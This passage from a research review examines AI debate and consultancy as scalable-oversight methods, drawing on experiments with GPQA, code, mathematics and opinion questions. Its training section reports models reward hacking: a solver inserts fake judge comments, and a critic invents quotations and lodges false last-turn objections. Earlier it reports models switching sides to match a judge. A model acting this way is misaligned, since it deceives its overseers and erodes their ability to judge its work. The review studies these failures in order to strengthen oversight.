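This gap is important because models may be poor substitutes for people on these questions. For example, debate's small benefit for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about whether debate would help a biologist judge a chemistry question.

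The experiments with the public don't fill the gap either. Someone who knows nothing about aviation can still understand the claim that an airliner flew. In GPQA, a person may need training to understand what the options mean, and a debater limited to 100 words has to explain that before arguing about which is right. Members of the public might therefore gain less from debates on GPQA than they did from Carro and colleagues' debates, while scientists from other fields might gain more because they can check some of the steps themselves.

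Khan and colleagues gave up on GPQA because their debaters knew too little to argue well. The best models now answer nearly all the Diamond questions correctly, so this is no longer an obstacle. Finding good judges is expensive but feasible. An experiment with 390 judgments each for debate, consultancy and direct answering would need 1,170 in total. At half an hour per judgment and $100 an hour, roughly what GPQA's own non-experts earned, the judging would cost about $58,500, or half of what it cost to create the dataset. If each scientist judged different questions under all three protocols, the researchers could compare the same person's results across protocols and would probably need fewer judgments.

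## What a judge must be able to check for a debate to help

Debate has helped some judges and not others. On science questions it is hard to see why, because most experiments record only which answer the judge chose. Code is easier to study because a researcher can run a program to find out which claims about it are true, then read the transcript to see whether the judge tested those claims or just believed one of the debaters.

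### Non-programmers judging answers about code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots from 2024 in which researchers at New York University asked people who could not program to judge debates about code. The team included Samuel Bowman and Julian Michael, who had both worked on GPQA. Five judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. They had a search engine and could see all the code, but they could not read it, so they faced a capability gap.

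In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies:

| Questions | AI | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

The two protocols differ by three judgements out of 40, far too few to show that consultancy is better. The team was more concerned that judges did so well with consultants. The pilots were meant to imitate an AI that can exploit a person's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should often have succeeded. For this reason, the postmortem does not count them as a negative result for debate.

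The 9 out of 10 in the second pilot is also less impressive than it looks. On average, judges gave the right answer a higher probability when the AI consultant argued against it (87.5%) than when the consultant defended it (65.6%). The overall average was 70%, which is possible only if eight of the ten consultants defended the right answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%.

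The models were bad at defending wrong answers. For a function that counts sentences that begin with "I", a GPT-4 Turbo consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contains one. It claimed that the phrase met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense, and the judge did not believe it. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. It defended wrong answers more readily on harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those. The team stopped after failing to find a level of difficulty that avoided both problems.

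According to their explanations, one judge worked through the computation step by step and reached the answer alone, while others looked for contradictions or a refusal to explain. One trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge asked. The consultant claimed that the program's list of values ended up as 0, 1, infinity, 2, and that the last value was the answer. Working through the code by hand gives 0, 1, 4, 2, so the consultant had the right answer but the wrong list. The judge could not have found this error by checking whether the consultant was consistent.

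Both wrong judgements in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, which was whether a function given the numbers 8 and 3 would output 22 or 222. The code printed in the postmortem outputs 222, because it subtracts 3 at each step and takes the remainders of 8, 5 and 2 after division by 3, which are all 2. The function looks like one that converts 8 into base 3, but a conversion would divide by 3 at each step and give 22. Anyone can do this arithmetic once they know what the symbols in the code mean, but a non-programmer has to learn that from the debaters or look it up.

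Judges rarely looked anything up. Some searched for the name of a variable, which has no meaning outside the function it appears in. According to the postmortem, without an outside source, a dishonest debater could invent its own version of the programming language and stay consistent with it. A reader suggested that judges could ask both AIs what to search for.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with language models as judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the procedure:

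1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy of the model, the critic, examines the solution, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. The two exchange rebuttals.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right.

For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic (open consultancy). In other conditions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

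The problems were nearly 1,000 competitive programming tasks, which can be graded with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. An update in June 2026 added more than 700 olympiad mathematics problems. The judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in plain GPQA.

### Separating judgement from a habit of saying yes

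The proposer was usually right, so a judge could score well by accepting every solution. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, corrects for this. It is the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 solutions are right, and three judges mark them:

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | J |
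|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |
| Examines each solution | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75% | 0.5 |

The judge who accepts everything has the highest accuracy but, like the coin-flipper, cannot tell right from wrong. Saying yes more or less often at random changes the acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions equally, so J stays at 0. J rises only if the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. It equals c − w, which determines judge accuracy in ordinary consultancy, and was needed here because the proposer's solutions were not evenly split between right and wrong.

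Elasky and colleagues originally reported macro-F1, a score that averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Michael, the first author of the study with human debaters on the QuALITY stories, objected that this score might favour debate. Judges score higher on it when they accept and reject solutions about equally often, and consultancy makes judges accept more. For example, if half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts 50% at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40.

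Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and measured its effect. For the larger Qwen models on code, the tendency to say yes accounted for about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead in macro-F1. When they recalculated the results with J, debate's lead was still statistically significant wherever they had claimed a gain.

They also published the differences in accuracy, and in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. A change in J is exactly twice the change in balanced accuracy, which gives the last column of this table:

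| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain in accuracy over consultancy | Gain in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 points | 0.29 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 points | 0.28 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 points | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 points | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 points | 0.12 |
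| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 points | 0.05 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 points | 0.02 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 points | −0.01 |

The gains in the first five rows are significant. In the first three, they come largely from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models on code, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 16% of all cases to 9%. The Qwen judge was right 88% of the time after debates, compared with the 74% it would have scored by accepting every solution. Judges of ordinary advisers have rarely done better than they would have by always accepting the adviser's answer.

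The mathematics results are less impressive than they look in the table, because the gpt-oss judge did no better after debates than when it saw only the solution. Its macro-F1 was 0.75 in both cases, compared with 0.68 after consultancies. Hearing a one-sided defence lowered the judge's score, and adding a critic only reversed that drop.

The size of debate's gain on code also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to be suspicious and to build its own test of the solution. With simpler instructions, the Qwen judge did better in consultancies and no worse in debates, and debate's lead in macro-F1 fell from 14 points to 7.

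### Checking the critic or trusting it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to verify, rather than as testimony to weigh against the proposer's.

In one of the programming tasks, for example, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of points, with a given number of points and a given total. Each point starts a branch made up of itself and every point below it, and the total is the sum of the sizes of these branches. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point's branch has three points and the two points hanging directly from it have branches of one point each. The proposer's program rejected a target total only if it was smaller than the number of points, so it would try to build an impossible tree with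 three points and a total of 3.

When the judge saw only the solution, it checked only the sample inputs, all of which the program handled correctly, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. This objection took some insight to find, but the judge only had to count to five to check it. The judge reworked the problem, tried three points with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

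In another task, a critic in the gpt-oss pair pointed out that the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was 0. The judge included this case in a table but wrote that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not. The judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence, although reading a few lines of code would have confirmed that the critic was right.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and mark whether the judge had checked anything itself. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had done so in 99% of consultancies and 98% of debates. For the two judges that debate did not help on code, the figure fell when a critic was present, from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No person checked Claude's markings, but a few doubtful cases could not explain a fall as large as the one for gpt-oss-20B.

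The evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is fairly good. On code, the critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were no better than their judges at classifying solutions. The researchers also narrowed the gap between critic and judge by having the larger Qwen model judge the same code debates. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 to 3 points of macro-F1, because the stronger judge did better without a critic and gained less from having one.

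It is less clear that judges must verify the critic's claims. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so those results cannot show whether a good critic would have been enough. The successful judges may also have followed the critic more than they checked it. On code, the larger Qwen critic was right 89% of the time, slightly more often than the judge reading its debates, so the judge could have done as well by copying it. When that critic was wrong, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Part of the drop is explained by the critic's mistakes tending to fall on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues say in their update that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping".

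Rebuttals made almost no difference in the three successful pairs on code and logic, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. One would expect this if judges either confirmed the critic's first objection or simply adopted its opinion.

Copying this critic works only because it gives its actual assessment. In adversarial debate, the opponent has to attack right answers too, so the judge can learn only from the content of an objection. A reader, Michael, objected that the cooperative design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with another model's help. Elasky and colleagues accepted this, and had chosen the design to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy. Their results show that an honest second opinion can improve a judge's verdicts, but it is still unknown whether these judges could resist a dishonest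 one.

### The same problem in a chemistry debate

Two invented disputes about 2-bromo-2-methylbutane illustrate how this might apply to science questions.

Suppose a question asks how much product one can get from 30.2 grams of the substance. The substance weighs 151 grams per mole, and the product weighs 70 grams per mole. The dishonest debater says that 30.2 grams is 0.02 moles, so the answer is 1.4 grams. The honest debater replies that 0.02 × 151 is only 3.02, so the amount must be 0.2 moles and the answer is 14 grams. A lay judge can check this multiplication on a calculator and see who is right, even if the dishonest debater sounds more knowledgeable about chemistry.

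Now suppose the question asks which product forms, and the debaters disagree about whether tert-butoxide is too bulky to reach the inner hydrogen atoms. The judge has nothing to calculate. The honest debater can still make part of the claim checkable, for instance with a drawing that shows three carbon groups crowded around the carbon next to the oxygen in tert-butoxide, and only one in ethoxide, a smaller base. The judge can count the groups but still has to trust that this much crowding changes the product.

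In the dispute about quantities, the honest debater only has to find the mistake and point to it. In the dispute about the reagent, pointing to the false claim leaves the judge with two opposing opinions. A trusted text can help, as the verified quotations did in GPQA-extractive, if the judge can tell that it applies. Being able to check simple arithmetic doesn't help the judge when the argument is obfuscated, because the honest debater cannot say which step to check.

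This may partly explain why debate helps weak judges so little on plain GPQA. Many of its questions depend on specialist knowledge of the second kind, although some, like the one about two quantum states, allow a shortcut that anyone can follow. Nobody seems to have sorted GPQA debates by whether the judge could check the decisive claim, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

Even a successful check may not settle which answer is right. In debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. If the same happens on a multiple-choice science question, a careful judge may confirm a real mistake in a debater's calculation and then wrongly reject that debater's answer.

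Faulty questions cause a related problem. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers attributed this to faults in the tasks. One required a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last, but its test was written for one day fewer. AI reviewers found some fault in 57% of the tasks. In cases like the date range, a judge who checks the arguments properly will disagree with the answer key.

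### Finding the errors in GPQA solutions

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence on whether models can supply objections worth checking in science. It collects worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors. One part, GPQA Diamond Plus, covers 191 of the 198 Diamond questions, each with a correct step-by-step solution and a deceptive one that argues for a wrong option. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and 20 specialists, most with PhDs, reviewed the drafts and rewrote or edited most of them. Their instructions were to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The dataset records the step at which each deceptive solution first goes wrong.

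The researchers showed models one solution at a time and asked whether it was correct and, if not, what the error was. J follows from the reported rates:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | J | Marked error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 4.2% | 0.51 | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 7.9% | 0.50 | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 25.1% | 0.41 | 41.0% |
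| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.34 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 31.9% | 0.22 | 31.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught as many flawed solutions as o3-mini, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones. Much of its apparent success at catching flaws came from a bias toward rejecting solutions, which J reveals as readily as a bias toward accepting them.

All five models recognized that a solution was flawed more often than they found the marked error (96% versus 62% for o3-mini). Some of this difference comes from the measurement, because experts can disagree about which step goes wrong first, and another model decided whether the explanations matched. Even a model shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labelled, matched the experts only 74% of the time. But a model can also reject a solution without finding the error, by solving the problem itself and getting a different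 answer.

Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code. o3-mini found the experts' objection to an argument about a program 60% of the time when the conclusion was wrong, but only 24% of the time when the conclusion was right and the reasoning was faulty. Human programmers found the objection 26% of the time in the second case.

Checking a critic's argument helps a judge only if the critic can usually find the actual error, and on these questions the models of early 2025 often could not. If the critic correctly calls a solution flawed but points to a sound step, a judge who checks that step will find nothing wrong and may accept the solution, while a judge who simply trusts the critic will correctly reject it.

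Recchia and colleagues tested models as critics and ran no debates, but they suggest using the weaker models to judge the stronger ones. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini is much better than Llama 3.3 70B at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, so using o3-mini as the critic and Llama as the judge would meet the condition that the critic be better than the judge. Because the dataset marks where each flawed solution first goes wrong, researchers could also check whether the judge rejected a solution because of its actual error.

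## How far the results can be compared

Judges were right in 49% of debates in one experiment and 88% in another. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the experiments.

| Experiment | Questions | Judges | Gap | Options (chance) | Baseline | Who picks the sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | Physics puzzles | Screened members of the public | Capability | 2 (50%) | None measured | Experimenters | Honest debaters could not always find the error |
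| Michael and colleagues | Long stories | People | Information | 2 (50%) | Consultancy, 74% | Experimenters | Debate, 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Long stories | People | Information | 2 (50%) | Direct answering, 60%; consultancy, 78% | Experimenters | Debate, 88% |
| GPQA's own test | GPQA | Scientists from other fields | No AI involved | 4 (25%) | Guessing | Nobody | Direct answering, 34% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | GPQA and four other sets | Models | Capability | 2 (50%) | Direct answering; consultancy | Experimenters | Debate beats consultancy, with little or no gain over direct answering |
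| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | GPQA-extractive and two other sets | Models | Both | 2 (50%) | Direct answering; consultancy | Experimenters | Debate beats direct answering for three of four judges |
| Bowman and colleagues | MMLU exam questions | Data workers | Capability | 4 (25%) | Model alone, 57.2% | The AI | People with the model, 75.4% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | Members of the public | Capability | 2 (50%) | Copying the model, 75% | The AI | Open consultancy, 74% |
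| Jiang and colleagues | GPQA and two other sets | Small models | Capability | 2 answers in dispute (50%) | Stronger model, 64.6% | Each AI | Debate, 49.2%; disagreement resolution, 62.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claims about technology | Members of the public | Capability | 2 (50%) | Same people before the debate, 41.3% | Experimenters | Debate, 57.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about Covid | People with firm views | Capability, plus web pages the judges could not open | 2 (50%) | Consultancy, 60.0% | Experimenters | Debate, 70.1% |
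| NYU code pilots | Output of short programs | Non-programmers | Capability | 2 (50%) | Consultancy, 19 of 20 | Experimenters | Debate, 16 of 20 |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code, logic and mathematics | Models | Capability | Accept or reject (J = 0) | Open consultancy | The AI, with a critic that may agree | J changes by −0.01 to 0.29 |

Khan and colleagues' human and model judges both gained 28 points over direct answering, while the judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues gained almost nothing on GPQA and similar questions. Khan and colleagues' judges had not seen the story the questions were about, so any accurate quotation gave them new information, whereas the judges in the 2024 study already had all the material. The use of human judges does not explain the difference, since the model judges gained just as much.

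When results are compared, the baseline can matter more than the final score. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time, which was no improvement because they would have scored 75% by copying the model. The people who read debates about technology improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, even though their final score was lower.

Scores on questions with different numbers of options also need converting before they can be compared. If people either know an answer or guess, the share they know is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). On that assumption, Bowman and colleagues' 75.4% with four options corresponds to knowing 67% of the answers, and Recchia and colleagues' 74% with two options corresponds to knowing 48%.

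Debate beat consultancy in most of the experiments, but Jiang and colleagues' judges did better with two independent advisers than with a debate. Two advisers give the judge both sides, as a debate does, so this comparison tests only whether having the models answer each other helps.

Some differences in results remain even when the design is the same. On the same programming tasks, debate raised J by 0.29 with one pair of models and had no clear effect with two other pairs.

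### Measuring what a protocol rewards

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols. It gives the example of a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score over 90% on those problems even though the judge never checks an answer.

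They propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it. Let p_F be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that one instead. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the AI has no incentive to tell the truth. A negative ASD would mean that the AI scores higher by lying.

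For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a formula based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values. They tested 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In some runs, the stronger models arguing to the judge could use a calculator, but the judge never could. They also included a protocol called propaganda as a stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and cannot ask questions.

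| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

For direct answering, the score reflects how much an AI would gain by agreeing with what the judge already thinks.

The Brier formula for ASD printed in the paper simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), so ASD is closer to judge accuracy than one would expect from the argument against accuracy. If a consultant defends the right answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the right answer is ½ + ½(p_T − p_F), or ½ + ASD/4. The same conversion works for debate. It gives average probabilities of 84% to 86% for debate, 81% for direct answering and 57% to 59% for consultancy.

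On this scale, debate leads direct answering by only 3 to 5 points, a difference that is hard to establish with 100 questions. Debate's large lead over consultancy and small lead over direct answering resemble the 2024 results on GPQA and similar tasks. ASD is most useful for open consultancy, where judge accuracy depends mainly on how often the adviser is right.

Consultancy did much worse than propaganda. The main intended difference between them is that the judge can question a consultant, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The propaganda models received the debaters' instructions, so they were told that an opponent would argue for the other answer.

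Consultancy scores also depend on how readily a judge agrees. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* sided with the consultant 72% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge that agrees this often can be right at most 78% of the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts so that its tendency to agree would not lower consultancy scores unnecessarily.

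An average ASD can also hide rare failures. If a protocol scores 1.5 on 95 questions and −1.5 on another five, its average is still 1.35, but an AI could learn to lie on those five. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend examining the worst cases in later work.

### Questions that AI models can now answer

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, so model debaters can now answer these questions well enough to argue about them. It is difficult, however, to find a model judge that cannot answer them too.

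In the experiment on technology claims, the large models already got most of the answers right without debate, so debate could correct only a few. If a judge gets 90% of the two-option Diamond questions right without debate, debate can correct its answers to only about 20 of the 198.

Researchers can use an older or smaller model as the judge instead. Jiang and colleagues' judges did little better than guessing on GPQA when working alone. But small models also reason poorly, and some tend to favour whichever side comes first. If debate fails with such a judge, the cause may be poor reasoning rather than a lack of expertise. A biologist judging a chemistry question reasons well but lacks the knowledge, and it is hard to find a model like that.

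GPQA came out in 2023, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training. A high score could therefore come from remembering the answers rather than working them out.

A judge that remembers an answer can ignore the debate, which makes protocols look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge has memorized 40% of the answers and always gives them. If debate raises its accuracy by 10 points on the other questions, the measured gain across all questions is only 6 points.

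*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that direct answering can serve as a control for what judges already know. This prevents researchers from crediting debate with remembered answers, but it does not restore the missing 4 points. To restore them, researchers could ask the judge each question several times with the options in different orders and remove the questions it reliably gets right. They would then need to collect new baseline answers from the judge, because some of its earlier wrong answers would have been bad luck. Newly written questions would be better still.

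High scores also leave few questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models each answer 96% of Diamond correctly, there can be at most about 16 such questions (8%), which is too few for a test based on disagreements.

GPQA's original non-experts knew roughly 12% of the answers, and there is no reason to think that similar people know many more today. The best models, however, now outscore the experts, so the gap between human judges and AI debaters is much wider than it was in 2023, and the test no longer fits the original sandwiching design.

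Human judges would now need stricter rules. The original non-experts could use the whole web, which today includes AI models that can answer nearly every question. Recchia and colleagues dealt with this by letting participants search the web but not use other AI tools.

### Debaters that do not believe their answer

A model that can answer a question correctly may argue badly for the wrong answer because its developers trained it to be honest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They used questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

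The researchers put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, then a reworded version. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer. Each pair of models then debated the remaining 145 questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

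When the debaters wrote at the same time, their Elo ratings were +111 for o3, +13 for Claude, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates. All four models had higher ratings in debates where they argued for what they believed than in debates where they argued against it.

When debaters took turns, o3 led Claude by 102 points overall, but the two were almost level when each argued for its own belief. Taking turns also gave the second speaker a significant advantage in five of the six pairings.

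However, models' arguments against their own beliefs looked better when read alone. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question and preferred the ones against the model's belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they do not know whether this applies to AI.

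A simpler explanation for both results is that the judge may have already agreed with the debaters on many questions. It chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though the debaters changed, so it probably had opinions of its own. If the debaters shared many of these opinions, such as that a judge should not take a bribe, then a model arguing for its own belief would often be arguing for something the judge already believed, and could win more often without arguing any better.

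These questions have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show how beliefs affect judge accuracy. But it points to a problem with experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer. The other debater may win because the truth is easier to defend, as Irving and colleagues hoped, or because its opponent is reluctant to lie. If reluctance alone lowered the dishonest debater's rating by 100 Elo points, judges who simply picked the more convincing debater would be right 64% of the time, but this advantage would disappear with a model that lies well.

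In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, debaters defended answers they had chosen themselves, and judges were right only 49.2% of the time. This fits the idea that judges scored higher in other studies partly because debaters were reluctant to defend answers they hadn't chosen. But the questions were also very hard and the judges weak, which could also explain the low score.

An AI that chooses its own side may still defend an answer it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues also told models that the judge was likely to disagree with their belief, and asked which side they wanted to defend. All four models switched sides much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. An adviser in open consultancy might similarly choose the answer the judge already favours.

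### Training debaters to win

In the science experiments, models were told to win debates but not trained to. Training could make honest debaters better at explaining the truth, or make dishonest ones more willing to argue for wrong answers and better at it. Researchers have tested this on stories, mathematics and code.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. The reward was the judge's confidence, so training needed no answer key. The paper reports that debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶), and that training consultants to persuade the judge produced no similar gain.

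That study still assigned each debater an answer. Two projects in 2026 instead had a model write its own solution to a mathematics problem while a second copy of the model learned to criticize it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, and its verdict determined the rewards for both copies. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran one of these projects and describe both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

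In the other project, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the other model could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

It may seem odd that the solutions improved while the judge got worse, but the solver only needs a right answer to pay better than a wrong one. Suppose 80% of solutions are right:

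| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 80% | 76% | 10 points |
| Misled by the critic | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30 points |

The second judge is much less accurate but gives the solver a stronger incentive to answer correctly, so a judge's accuracy can be a poor predictor of what training will produce.

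Kenton and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task better. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Eight verdicts decided each reward, so if six favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

As a baseline, they trained the solver without a critic. This is close to Roger's proposal for open consultancy, since the model chooses an answer, argues for it and receives the judge's approval as its reward. For an upper reference point, they rewarded the solver using the true answers. These are the peak scores on problems the models had not trained on:

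| Training | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The difference matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

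Part of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline with equally slow training would show how much of the benefit came from the critic. The reported 99.9% probability that debate was better also overstates the certainty of the 2-point difference in peak accuracy, because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

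Debate also needed tight word limits, because a critic that could write as much as it liked won almost every time by producing long objections. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The critic still learned to raise trivial objections, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end, which suggests that training may remove a debater's reluctance to argue for something false.

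The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solutions, though it had not helped with the stronger judge. This partly supports the idea that weaker judges need longer debates.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing the models' weights. It generated solutions and criticisms for 28 problems in code, visual logic and formal proofs, then selected those that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate on code, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the critic's best objections made no clear difference. But Kenton and colleagues found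 in early tests that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment says that selecting from so few samples may put too little pressure on the solver for a better critic to matter.

None of these experiments used science questions. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often check an objection by working out the answer. A judge without the relevant training can rarely do this on GPQA.

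A critic that can classify solutions correctly may still struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

GPQA, with only 448 questions, is also too small to train on safely. Models trained on a fifth of the mathematics problems learned faster but generalized less well to new problems. Researchers would probably have to train debaters on other science questions and keep GPQA for the final test.
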